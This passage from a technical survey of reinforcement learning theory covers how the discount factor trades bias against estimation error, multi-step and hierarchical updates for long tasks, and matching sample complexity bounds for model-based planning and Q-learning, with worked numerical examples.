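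A small example shows how the extra freedom does damage. In some state, actions a and b each lead with probability 1/2 to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise to one that always gives 0. Action a also gives an immediate reward of 0.5, so it is better. The planner knows the rewards but has only ten samples of each action. If b reached the good state in one more sample than a did, the estimated value of b's future rewards is higher by γh/10. At γ = 0.99 this is 9.9, far more than a's advantage of 0.5, so the planner chooses b.

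| γ | Chance that the planner picks b |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% |

A low γ leads to the wrong action in a slightly different MDP. If action a reached the good state with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, choosing it would reduce the value at γ_eval = 0.99 by 9.4. A planner with γ = 0.5 would still choose it, even if it knew the probabilities exactly. Ten samples per action aren't enough to tell the two MDPs apart.

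### The trade-off as a bound

Jiang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the loss under γ_eval. Let N be the number of policies that can be optimal at γ, and suppose the planner has n samples of every state-action pair. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most

(h_eval − h) + 2ch², where c = √( log(2SAN/δ) / (2n) ).

The first term is the bias from using a shorter horizon, the same quantity as Petrik and Scherrer's discount error. The second is the estimation error, and its proof is similar to the sample count in the previous section. Because the planner's policy depends on the samples, Jiang and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to all N candidate policies at once, which is why c contains log N.

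For fixed N, the sum is smallest at h = 1/(4c). Since c is proportional to 1/√n, quadrupling the data doubles the best effective horizon. At h = 1/(4c), the estimation term equals h/2, so the bound is h_eval − h/2.

For 10 states, 2 actions, N = 1,024, δ = 0.1 and γ_eval = 0.99, the numbers are:

| Samples per pair | γ with the smallest bound | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 0 | 99.5 |
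| 10,300 | 0.9 | 95 |
| 258,000 | 0.98 | 75 |
| 1.03 million | 0.99 | 50 |

No policy can lose more than 100, so even with 10,000 samples per pair the bound is almost uninformative about the size of the loss. This is true beyond the example, because whenever the formula gives its lowest bound at a horizon shorter than the task's, that bound is more than half of h_eval.

The main weakness is the bias term, which counts every reward beyond the shorter horizon as lost, even if the agent will collect it anyway. With γ_eval = 0.9, planning for the machine at γ = 0.5 leads to always running it hard, which loses 7.34 − 6.90 = 0.44, while the bias term is 8. Planning with any γ above 0.87 gives the right policy and loses nothing. A sharper estimation term would not fix the bound. If it grew only with h^(3/2), as the third-power sample bound in the previous section suggests, a given h would become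 the best choice with far less data, but the bound at that h would still be h_eval − h/3.

The number of candidate policies, N, also matters less than the overfitting explanation implies, at least in small problems. Reducing N from 1,024 to 1 makes c about a third smaller, whereas h² grows by a factor of 10,000 as γ rises from 0 to 0.99. Most of the benefit of a lower γ in this bound therefore comes from the smaller range of values and from errors accumulating over a shorter horizon. N matters more in larger MDPs, because log N can grow in proportion to S.

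### Experiments on random MDPs

The bound does predict the right direction. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with 10 states and 2 actions, in which each action can lead to five of the ten states and the mean rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. For each MDP they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions, or an average of 2.5 to 25 samples per state-action pair. They then planned with eleven values of γ, from 0 to 0.99, and measured how much each policy lost in the true MDP at γ_eval = 0.99.

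The loss was U-shaped in γ, and the best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual MDP. The average best γ stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, while the task's was 100. At 25 samples per pair, the bound is still smallest at γ = 0 if N is 1,024. In the MDP whose results the paper plots, the average loss was at most about 5, while the bound was more than 99. Such short horizons probably suffice because the transitions are so random that the effect of a single choice fades within a few steps.

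A related experiment, with known rewards and 2 to 20 samples per pair, shows the overfitting directly. As γ rose towards 0.99, the policy's value kept improving in the estimated MDP, but in the true MDP it improved at first and then got worse.

A similar pattern appeared in a planner with a correct model but limited computing time. The planner, UCT, looks ahead by simulating many runs from the current state. On a benchmark in which a robot has to find and sample valuable rocks, the best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

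Nobody knows the best γ in advance, so Jiang and colleagues chose it by cross-validation. They planned using part of the data and evaluated the resulting policy, with γ_eval, in a model estimated from the rest. No fixed γ was best for all amounts of data, but cross-validation came close to the best fixed value at each size. However, a model estimated from a small validation set has too little randomness, so a short-sighted policy may look better in it than it is.

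### Discounting as a penalty on large values

Many learning algorithms never build a model of the transitions. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what a lower γ does in one such family, temporal-difference (TD) learning. After observing a step from s to s′ with reward r, the simplest TD method changes its estimate V(s) by a small multiple of

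r + γV(s′) − V(s).

A little algebra turns this into an update with the task's own discount factor. The expression equals γ/γ_eval times

(γ_eval/γ)·r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)·V(s).

Compared with ordinary TD learning at γ_eval, the rewards are slightly larger, the steps are slightly smaller, and an extra last term pulls V(s) towards zero. Adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the squared error, with λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ), has the same effect. Statisticians use penalties of this kind, called regularizers, to keep estimates from fitting the noise in small samples.

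For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the rewards are multiplied by 1.1 and the pull is 0.1·V(s). In a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the estimate settles where 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0. The solution is V = 10, which is the state's value at γ = 0.9.

The penalty applies to a state each time it appears in the data, so rarely visited states, whose estimates are the least reliable, get the least regularization. If the data cover all states equally and the algorithm stores a separate value for each, the penalty is the same as the standard L2 penalty on the parameters.

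Amit and colleagues tested both penalties with γ_eval = 0.99, averaging results over 1,000 random 4×4 grid worlds. With little data, a lower γ made the value estimates clearly more accurate, and the L2 penalty helped about as much. Both methods helped less when the data covered the states unevenly, as the algebra suggests, and when the process mixed fast, meaning that its state soon depended little on where it started. When mixing is slow, a short run represents the whole state space poorly, so the estimates need more regularization.

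Amit and colleagues also cite a 2001 result by Kakade that a lower discount factor introduces less bias when the process mixes fast, if the goal is a high average reward per step. Fast mixing therefore makes a low γ safer, but also less necessary.

Amit and colleagues also trained TD3, a widely used method for continuous control, on simulated robots with at most 200,000 steps of experience. They repeated each setting with 20 random seeds and measured the undiscounted return. With 200,000 steps, a γ of around 0.99 worked best. With less experience, lower values generally did better, such as 0.8 for a four-legged robot. An L2 penalty with γ fixed at 0.999 helped less than lowering γ on some robots and more on others. They recommend searching over γ for each task and amount of data.

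### When the reward is far away

The main objection to lowering γ is that it isn't feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, such as reaching a distant goal, as Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) write in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*.

A low γ can change what the agent prefers. At γ = 0.9, an agent would rather take a reward of 0.01 at once than pursue a goal that is worth 1 but 50 steps away. Even if nothing competes with the goal, it becomes hard to learn which way to go. Suppose the goal is d steps away and a wrong action wastes one step. The right action has value γ^d and the wrong one γ^(d+1), a difference of γ^d(1−γ). For d = 500:

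| γ | Difference in value |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.99 | 0.000066 |
| 0.998 | 0.00074 |
| 0.9999 | 0.000095 |

An exact planner would find the shortest path for any γ above zero. A neural network can't represent action values to 24 decimal places, so at γ = 0.9 its choice between the two actions is effectively random. The difference between the two actions' values is largest at γ = d/(d+1), where the effective horizon is about as long as the path.

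This need not contradict Petrik and Scherrer, who used sparse rewards as an argument for a lower γ. In Tetris, a reward arrives every few pieces, so a horizon of seven pieces usually contains at least one, whereas a horizon of seven steps contains none when the only reward is 500 steps away.

Taking logarithms is a partial answer. The logarithm of γ^d is d·log γ, so one wasted step changes it by the same amount at any distance, 0.105 for γ = 0.9. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, where the networks output the logit of the Q-value, log(Q/(1−Q)), which is approximately log Q when Q is small. They found that using these logits to train the policy was crucial on long tasks.

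Another approach is to raise γ during training. Deep Q-networks, which use a neural network as the Q-function, can be unstable when γ is high because each update passes on most of the error in the next state's value. Starting with a low γ and increasing it in stages can reduce the number of learning steps they need, although the final policy must still be learned at the high γ. According to Amit and colleagues, Prokhorov and Wunsch showed the benefit of such a schedule in 1997, and OpenAI used a similar one in its large-scale game-playing system in 2018.

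### Longer steps instead of a lower discount factor

Park and colleagues keep γ high and reduce the number of updates between an action and its reward. Ordinary Q-learning moves Q(s,a) towards the reward of one step plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. A multi-step method adds up the rewards of n recorded steps and uses the estimate only after those:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1)·r_(n−1) + γ^n · maxₐ Q(s_n, a).

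The rewards keep their full weight, but the error of the old estimate is now multiplied by γ^n instead of γ. If every update adds an error of up to ε, the total error is at most ε/(1−γ^n). At γ = 0.999, this bound is 1,000ε for n = 1 and about 20ε for n = 50.

Park and colleagues used a simulated combination lock to test whether errors build up in this way. The lock has H states in a row. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the end, with no discounting. They trained Q-networks with n = 1 and n = 64 on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, choosing the data so that each method saw all relevant cases equally often.

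Both versions satisfied their own update equations about equally well, but the one-step network's Q-values were much further from the true ones, and the error grew with distance from the end of the lock. This matches the theory in the section on value functions, where the error can be up to 1/(1−γ) times as large as the Bellman residual. The one-step network's success rate also dropped faster as the lock got longer. A bigger network, a lower learning rate or slower target updates helped little or not at all.

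The main experiments used four simulated robot tasks and recorded data sets of one million to one billion steps, up to a thousand times the usual size. In each task the robot had to reach a given goal state, and γ was 0.999. None of the four standard methods tested could solve all the tasks, even with a billion steps of data, and all four scored zero on the task with eight cubes. A network of 591 million parameters, 35 times the usual size, did not master the tasks either.

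Park and colleagues compared an ordinary one-step method with a version that differed only in using 25 or 50 steps per update. They also built SHARSA, which has a hierarchy of two policies. One picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead, and the other chooses the actions to get there. The success rates below are for the largest data sets after one million of the five million training steps:

| Task | One-step | Multi-step | SHARSA |
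|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 5% | 82% | 48% |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19% | 20% | 93% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 11% | 7% | 56% |
| Rearranging eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Multi-step updates greatly improved results on the maze task but, at this stage of training, on none of the others. Some gains came later. By the end of training on ten million steps of data, the multi-step method solved the smaller puzzle 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the one-step method. The cube tasks needed the hierarchy, which suggests that errors in the value function were not the only obstacle. Park and colleagues argue that choosing the best action for a distant goal requires learning a complicated function, which subgoals break into simpler parts.

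These experiments don't show that a lower γ would have helped, because γ was the same throughout. Conditions were also idealized, since the agents received exact positions instead of camera images. More data didn't always help SHARSA, which ended at 36% on the cubes with 100 million steps of data and at 21% with a billion.

Multi-step updates also have their own bias, because the n recorded steps include any mistakes made by whoever collected the data. Suppose action a earns 1 if the right action follows it and 0 otherwise, while action b always earns 0.6. If the data contain the right follow-up half the time, a two-step update gives a an average of 0.5 and the learner prefers b. More data of the same kind won't change this, but one-step updates would find that a can earn 1. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their methods assume nearly optimal behaviour within short stretches of the data.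 *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways shortening the horizon can make it impossible to identify the optimal policy from recorded data.

### Distant goals in the training data

A long horizon can harm a policy even if its training involves no value function. Zhou and colleagues studied policies that take a goal as an extra input. The training data contain no goals, so the usual method treats a later state in the same recorded run as the goal the agent was pursuing. In one set of experiments, γ determines how far ahead that state is, on average about 1/(1−γ) steps, rather than discounting rewards.

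Longer tasks are harder anyway, so Zhou and colleagues separated the distance to the goals in training from the distance in testing. During testing, a perfect planner gave every policy nearby subgoals at a fixed distance. Policies trained to imitate the recorded actions still got much worse as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the method.

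The explanation is that a distant goal reveals little about the next action. Someone can place three cubes in six different orders, so the final arrangement hardly indicates which cube to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a later state carries about the current action never increases with the delay. The policy therefore learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal, even when the goal is close. Replacing some training goals with unrelated states removes information without changing the distances of the other goals, and it lowered success for every method.

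As a remedy, they first train a policy on nearby goals only. They then train a second policy, for distant goals, to match both the first policy's actions and how those actions respond to small changes in the state. Adding this to an existing method raised the success rate from 4% to 30% on a three-cube task and from 73% to 87% for a four-legged robot in a giant maze. On the same data sets, which are much smaller than those of Park and colleagues, SHARSA reached 2% and 72%.

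## From 2018: matching bounds, and the extra cost of Q-learning

The upper and lower bounds proved in 2013 on the number of samples needed for planning with the task's own γ both contained 1/((1−γ)³ε²). However, the upper bound for Q* held only for errors ε below 1, and the upper bound for policies required an even smaller ε in MDPs with many states. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers extended the upper bounds to every meaningful ε and removed unnecessary logarithms. They also proved that the number of samples needed by Q-learning, which learns without building a model, has a fourth factor of 1/(1−γ).

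### Where the guarantees start

An upper limit on ε implies a minimum number of samples. With n samples per state-action pair, the third-power bound gives an error of about 1/√((1−γ)³n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the theorem covers only errors up to 1, it gives no guarantee until n reaches 1/(1−γ)³.

| Largest ε covered | Samples per pair before the guarantee starts | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
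|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/(1−γ)³ | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1/√(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ)² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1/(1−γ) | 1/(1−γ) | 100 | 1,000 |

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such a minimum a sample size barrier. It matters most for long horizons. At γ = 0.999, an error of 100 is a tenth of the largest possible value, and the third-power formula suggests that 100,000 samples per pair are enough to achieve it. But a theorem limited to ε ≤ 1 applies only with at least a billion samples per pair, and one limited to ε ≤ 1/√(1−γ) applies only with at least a million. With 100,000 samples, the older fourth-power bound gives an error of about 3,200, more than three times the largest possible value.

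The minimum in the last row of the table cannot be lowered further. In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and a leaving probability of 0.01, ten samples contain no departure about 90% of the time. They then look the same as samples from a state that lasts forever, which is worth about twice as much.

### Good policies without the greedy loss

*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (Sidford, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that the number of samples needed to find an ε-optimal policy scales with the third power of 1/(1−γ) for every ε up to 1 and any number of states. Estimating Q* and then acting greedily would raise the exponent from three to five because of the greedy-policy bound.

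To avoid this loss, their algorithm keeps a value estimate v and a policy π such that v ≤ T_πv in every state, which means that taking one step with π and then receiving v is worth at least v. Applying T_π repeatedly to v never lowers the values, and they converge to V^π, the true value of π. So v ≤ V^π ≤ V*, and if v is within ε of V*, V^π is too. The condition rules out the earlier example, in which an error of 0.1 makes an agent stay in a worthless state forever. The estimate for that state was 19.9, but staying for one step and then receiving the estimate was worth only 19.701.

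The second ingredient is variance reduction. Value iteration needs the expected value of the next state in every sweep, and estimating it afresh each time is wasteful because v changes little between sweeps. Sidford and colleagues fix a reference v₀ that is within some distance u of V* and write

Pv = Pv₀ + P(v − v₀).

They estimate the first term once, from a large batch of samples. The entries of v − v₀ are at most about u, so about 1/(1−γ)² samples per sweep are enough to estimate the second term to within (1−γ)u, whatever u is. After about 1/(1−γ) sweeps the error has halved, and the new estimate becomes the reference.

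Each halving therefore takes about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair for the sweeps and, by the variance argument from 2013, 1/((1−γ)³u²) for the large batch. When u is below 1, the batch needs more samples than the sweeps, and the total matches the lower bound. When u is above 1, the sweeps need more, and accepting a less accurate answer doesn't reduce that number. The guarantee therefore requires at least about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per pair.

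### Estimates that depend on the same samples

The plug-in method is simpler, but its analysis has to deal with a dependence. By the identity behind the simulation lemma, the error in the value of the estimated optimal policy π̂ is

V^π̂ − V̂* = γ(I − γP_π̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V̂*.

Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply directly to V̂* because V̂* depends on the samples behind P̂, so its sample average can be far from its true average. For example, with 100 equally likely next states and 50 samples, the function that is 1 on every sampled state and 0 elsewhere has a sample average of 1 but a true average of at most 0.5. The 2013 proof needed n to grow with S to rule this out.

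Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, found that V̂* is much more constrained than that. The samples drawn at a state s affect the values of the other states only through a single number, V̂*(s). Once this number is fixed at u, the Bellman equations of the other states determine all the remaining values without any data from s. To give s the value u, they make it absorbing, so that every action in s stays there and gives a reward of (1−γ)u per step.

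For each fixed u, the resulting value function is independent of the samples from s, so Bernstein's inequality applies to it. Setting u to V̂*(s) gives V̂*, but V̂*(s) depends on the samples. The proof therefore applies the inequality at each point of a grid of about 1/(1−γ)² points covering the plausible range of V̂*(s). Changing u changes each value of the function by at most the same amount, so V̂* is always close to the function for some u on the grid.

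At γ = 0.99 the grid has 10,000 points, which adds log 10,000, or 9.2, to the logarithm in the bound. With 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, log(SA/δ) is also 9.2, so the grid doubles the logarithm. A separate grid for each of the 100 state values would add a hundred times as much.

Agarwal and colleagues used this device to prove the third-power bound in 1/(1−γ) for the plug-in method at every ε up to 1/√(1−γ). The bound holds for any planner that solves the estimated MDP to within about (1−γ)ε, even when the estimated transition probabilities are poor. For example, with a million states, γ = 0.99 and ε = 10, about 10,000 samples per state-action pair are enough, ignoring constants and logarithms. At least 99% of the entries in each estimated row of the transition matrix are then zero.

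The remaining limit on ε comes from a circular step. Bernstein's inequality contains the standard deviation of V̂*, whereas Sobel's variance equation applies to the true value of the policy. The two functions differ by at most E, the unknown error itself, so the argument yields

E ≤ (main term) + αE, where α is about 1/((1−γ)√n).

This limits E only if α is below 1, which means that n must exceed 1/(1−γ)².

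Li and colleagues removed that condition by expanding the error into a series and bounding each term separately. They also applied the absorbing-state argument to the estimated optimal policy instead of its values. This is difficult when policies are nearly tied, because a tiny change in u can switch the planner from one to another. They therefore add a small random amount to each reward, which very likely puts the best policy ahead of all others by a clear margin, so that a nearby grid point gives the same policy. A second version leaves the rewards unchanged and selects actions conservatively. Both cover the full range of ε, so their guarantees start at about 1/(1−γ) samples per pair. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, then showed that the plug-in method needs neither change, although their bound contained the cube of a logarithm.

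### Two points instead of a grid

In November 2026, Zurek and Chen proved that

n = 1369·log(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples per pair are enough for every ε up to 1/(1−γ), both to estimate Q* and to find an ε-optimal policy. The logarithm no longer contains 1/(1−γ) or 1/ε. This is especially useful for problems without discounting, where one approach is to solve discounted problems whose effective horizon grows as ε shrinks.

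To remove these terms they had to do without the grid. Take a state s and the action a that the estimated optimal policy chooses there. The other actions cause no difficulty, since deleting one of them leaves V̂* unchanged. Let V_u be the value function with s fixed at u, and define the residual

φ(u) = (u − r(s,a))/γ − Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V_u(s′).

φ(u) is zero when u satisfies the true Bellman equation for action a. The same function with the estimated probabilities of the pair (s,a), written φ̂, is zero at û = V̂*(s). Subtracting one function from the other at û shows that φ(û) equals the entry of (P̂ − P)V̂* for this pair, which is the error to be controlled.

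Both functions increase with u, because when u rises by d, the first term rises by d/γ and the sum by at most d. Let B be the error bound from Bernstein's inequality, and let u₋ and u₊ be the points where φ equals −B and B. These points don't depend on the samples from (s,a), so the inequality applies at both. With high probability, φ̂ is therefore at most 0 at u₋ and at least 0 at u₊. Because φ̂ is increasing, û lies between the two points, and because φ is increasing, φ(û) lies between −B and B. Zurek and Chen call this Bellman residual bracketing.

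In the two-state example with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, φ(u) is about 0.0201u − 1.01, which is zero at the true value of 50.3. For B = 0.2, the two points are 40.3 and 60.2. If the estimate of p is within 0.0033 of the truth, φ̂ has the same sign as φ at both points, so the estimated value lies between them. With 10,000 samples, 0.0033 is more than three standard deviations of the estimate of p.

The full proof also has to compare the variance of V_u at the endpoints with the variance at û. Zurek and Chen bound the difference between these variances by the difference between the residuals. Bounding it by the distance between the points instead would bring back the minimum of 1/(1−γ)² samples.

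The constant of 1369 is a serious limitation at moderate horizons. For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires 16.4 billion samples per state-action pair at ε = 1, and it guarantees nothing below 1.6 million. For estimating Q*, the simple fourth-power bound requires fewer samples until the effective horizon reaches about 3,300. For finding a policy, the simple bound grows with the sixth power of the horizon, and the new bound requires fewer samples from an effective horizon of about 10.

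### The lower bound, repaired

The 2013 lower bound, SA·log(SA/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²) up to a constant, was meant to cover adaptive algorithms, which choose each query after seeing the results of earlier ones. Zurek and Chen found two gaps in its proof. The proof assumes that samples from one state-action pair are useless for estimating another, but in the construction several pairs share an unknown parameter. It also treats the errors at different pairs as independent once the number of samples from each is fixed. But an adaptive algorithm can decide how often to sample one pair based on samples from another, and the sample counts then make the errors dependent.

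Their replacement covers algorithms that fix the number of samples for each state-action pair in advance, as the plug-in method does. It uses S−1 copies of the repeating state. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ordinary actions repeat the state with probability 0.99. One known action in each state repeats it with probability 0.99005, and a single hidden action somewhere in the MDP repeats it with probability 0.9901. The values are 50.25, 50.38 and 50.50, respectively.

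The known action is the best choice in every state except the one with the hidden action, so a good enough policy reveals where the hidden action is. There are (S−1)(A−1) places to look. With so many candidates, some ordinary action is likely to resemble the hidden one by chance unless n grows with log(SA). The total number of samples must be at least

SA·log(SA/(8δ)) / (69,984(1−γ)³ε²)

for ε up to 1/54 of the largest value. Together with the upper bound, this settles how the number of samples grows with S, A, δ, ε and the effective horizon. It doesn't settle the number itself, because the two constants differ by a factor of about 96 million.

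A 2020 lower bound by Feng and colleagues shows that adaptive sampling can't avoid the third power either. The bound has log(1/δ) instead of log(SA/δ), which for 500 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05 is 3.0 instead of 9.2. Adaptive sampling might avoid the log(SA) term, for example by no longer sampling actions that already look poor, but the known bounds don't show whether it can.

### Q-learning and its step sizes

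Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values and discards each sample after using it. When action a in state s leads to s′, the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1−η)Q(s,a) + η[ r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) ],

where the step size η sets the weight of the new sample. To compare it with the plug-in method, theorists let it draw one sample for every pair in each iteration, so the number of iterations is again the number of samples per pair.

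A natural choice is η = 1/t in iteration t, which gives all samples equal weight. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Learning Rates for Q-learning* (2003) that the number of iterations can then grow exponentially with 1/(1−γ). This happens even with one state, one action and no reward. The true value is zero, and each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − (1−γ)/t. After T iterations the estimate has shrunk only by a factor of about T^(1−γ), so halving it takes about 2^(1/(1−γ)) iterations, or about 10³⁰ for γ = 0.99. Convergence is this slow because the early targets, computed from a bad estimate, keep their full weight in the average.

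Larger steps solve this problem. Even-Dar and Mansour showed that η = 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1, gives a polynomial rate. Their bound depends least on the horizon when ω = 4/5, where it is of order 1/((1−γ)⁵ε^2.5). With another step size, η = 1/(1+(1−γ)t), the estimate in the example without rewards shrinks by a factor of exactly 1+(1−γ)T after T iterations, so reducing it from 100 to 1 takes 9,900 iterations. Martin Wainwright's *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) gives a bound for this step size with the fifth power of 1/(1−γ) and the correct 1/ε². For one hard problem, his theory predicted a fourth power, and simulations matched this prediction.

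Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) settled the exponent of 1/(1−γ) in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* by proving that, for ε below 1, Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations, ignoring logarithms. Their upper bound holds for every MDP, and their lower bound uses one with only four states and two actions. With a single action per state, Q-learning becomes TD learning, which evaluates a fixed policy, and the exponent is three, so the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the maximum over actions. The upper bound also has the fourth power when the data come from one continuous run instead of a simulator.

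### How the maximum costs a power

The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, even if each estimate is right on average. In the two-state example with two identical actions, γ = 0.99, p = 0.01 and a constant step size of 0.0001, noise makes the two Q-values in state 1 differ by about 0.04 on average in the long run. Their maximum is therefore about 0.02 above their mean. Every update passes this excess on to the next estimate, and over about 50 discounted visits to state 1 it adds up to an overestimate of about 1.0. With only one action, there is no such bias, and the random error has a standard deviation of about 0.25.

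The plug-in method also takes a maximum, but Q-learning compares the actions using far less data. In Q-learning, the difference between the two Q-values depends mainly on the last 1/η = 10,000 samples of each action. The values take about 500,000 iterations to settle, because information has to pass through the state's own estimate many times. With 500,000 samples of each action, the plug-in method would use all of them for the comparison and overestimate by only about 0.2.

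A rough calculation gives the exponent. A single target in the repeating state has a standard deviation of about 1/√(1−γ). The noise in the comparison is √η times this, and accumulation multiplies it by another 1/(1−γ), so the bias is about √η/(1−γ)^(3/2). Keeping the bias below ε requires η to be about (1−γ)³ε², the same order as the constant step size that Li and colleagues use. The values need about 1/(η(1−γ)) iterations to settle, which is about 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) for this η.

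Not every modification of Q-learning is known to help. Speedy Q-learning, from 2011, doubles the memory and computation, but its bound has the same fourth power of the effective horizon that Li and colleagues later proved for plain Q-learning. Double Q-learning is a popular remedy for overestimation, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody has proved it needs fewer samples.

Variance reduction recovers the third power. Wainwright's version, in *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019), works in rounds, each with a fixed reference table Q̄. According to *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023), the algorithm first averages the update targets for Q̄ over a large batch. In each later step it draws a new sample, computes the target once from the current Q and once from Q̄, and adds the difference to the batch average. Both targets use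 the same random next state, so most of the noise cancels. If Q is within 1 of Q̄ everywhere, the difference stays between −1 and 1 whatever the next state is, whereas an ordinary target changes by about 50 when the process leaves state 1.

Comparisons between actions now depend on the large batch. The result matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor for ε below 1. Like the guarantee for the algorithm of Sidford and colleagues, it requires at least about 1/(1−γ)³ samples per state-action pair.

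### When rare outcomes dominate

All these exponents are for the expected return. An agent that cares about risk may need exponentially more data. The usual example is the entropic risk measure, which replaces the expectation of a random amount X by

ρ(X) = −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βX)].

The agent is risk-averse when β is positive and risk-seeking when β is negative. As β approaches zero, ρ approaches the expectation. For β = 0.1, an even chance of 100 or 0 is worth only 6.9. The recursive version replaces the expectation over next states in the Bellman equation with ρ.

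Suppose the next state is worth 100, except that with probability p it is worth 0. If p is 1 in 22,000, the expected value falls by less than 0.005, but for β = 0.1 the entropic value falls from 100 to 93. Before the agent can estimate such a p, it has to see the event happen, which takes about e^(β·100) = 22,000 samples. A change of ε in the value corresponds to a relative change of about βε in p, so the agent needs about 1/(βε)² occurrences. This agrees with a lower bound by Mortensen and Talebi for the discounted problem, which up to logarithms is

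SA·e^(|β|/(1−γ)) / (β²ε²).

At γ = 0.99, β = 0.1 and ε = 1, this is 2.2 million samples per pair, not far from the third-power formula's one million. At γ = 0.999, the exponential factor alone is about 10⁴³.

Mortensen and Talebi's upper bound had twice the exponent of the lower bound. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, removed the extra exponential factor by a better analysis of the same plug-in method. For estimating Q*, their bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ)². For finding a policy, the gap is larger by a further factor, the smaller of S and 1/(1−γ)².

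The exponent depends on the largest possible return, which in some problems is much smaller than the horizon. *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (Essakine and Vernade, 2026) studies undiscounted episodes of H steps without a simulator. Its lower bound grows as e^(|β|G), where G is the largest total reward possible in an episode. For small ε, its algorithm matches this bound up to logarithms and a factor that depends only on β. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and is at most 1, then G is at most 1 however long the episode lasts.

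Other risk measures are less demanding. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, analyse a family in which a utility function u describes how much the agent dislikes losses. Their bound for estimating Q* is of order

SA·u(−1/(1−γ))² / ((1−γ)²ε²),

so it depends on the utility of the largest possible loss. For entropic risk this utility is exponential in the effective horizon. For conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, it is only −1/((1−γ)τ), and the bound for finding a policy is polynomial, of order SA/((1−γ)⁶τ²ε²).

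They also prove that if u is minus infinity for some losses, no finite number of samples is enough for all MDPs. An agent that judges each action by its worst possible next state has such a utility. However many samples it draws, a disastrous next state could still be too unlikely to appear in them.

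## From 2019: derivatives of the value function and policy gradient methods

Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning and the plug-in method first estimate values and then derive a policy from them. The policy depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters, which the algorithm repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the value fastest. Until 2019 the usual guarantee was only that the parameters reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero, and the policy at such a point need not be good. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, by Agarwal and colleagues, bounded the number of steps needed to reach a nearly optimal policy. Several of its bounds depend on how fast the gradient can change, and therefore on the second derivative of the value function.

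### Differentiating the resolvent

Let the transition matrix P of a policy depend on a number α while the rewards stay fixed. Write M for the resolvent (I − γP)⁻¹, and D₁ and D₂ for the first and second derivatives of P with respect to α. The product M(I − γP) equals I whatever α is, so its derivative is zero. By the product rule,

(dM/dα)(I − γP) − γMD₁ = 0, and so dM/dα = γMD₁M.

Differentiating puts a second resolvent next to the first. Since V = Mr,

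dV/dα = γMD₁V,

which is the identity behind the simulation lemma, applied to an infinitely small change of P. To differentiate γMD₁Mr once more, one applies the rule for dM/dα to each of the two resolvents and also differentiates D₁:

d²V/dα² = 2γ²MD₁MD₁V + γMD₂V.

V can be as large as 1/(1−γ), and each M in front of it can add another factor of 1/(1−γ). The first derivative can therefore be of order 1/(1−γ)² and the second of order 1/(1−γ)³, and each further derivative can add one more power. V is less sensitive to changes in the rewards. It is linear in them, so its derivative with respect to a reward is an entry of the resolvent, and all further derivatives are zero.

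In the two-state example V is 1/(1−γ(1−p)). Its first derivative with respect to p is −γ/(1−γ(1−p))² and its second is 2γ²/(1−γ(1−p))³. For γ = 0.99:

| p | V | First derivative | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −9,900 | 1,960,200 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | −2,500 | 249,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | −83 | 1,510 |

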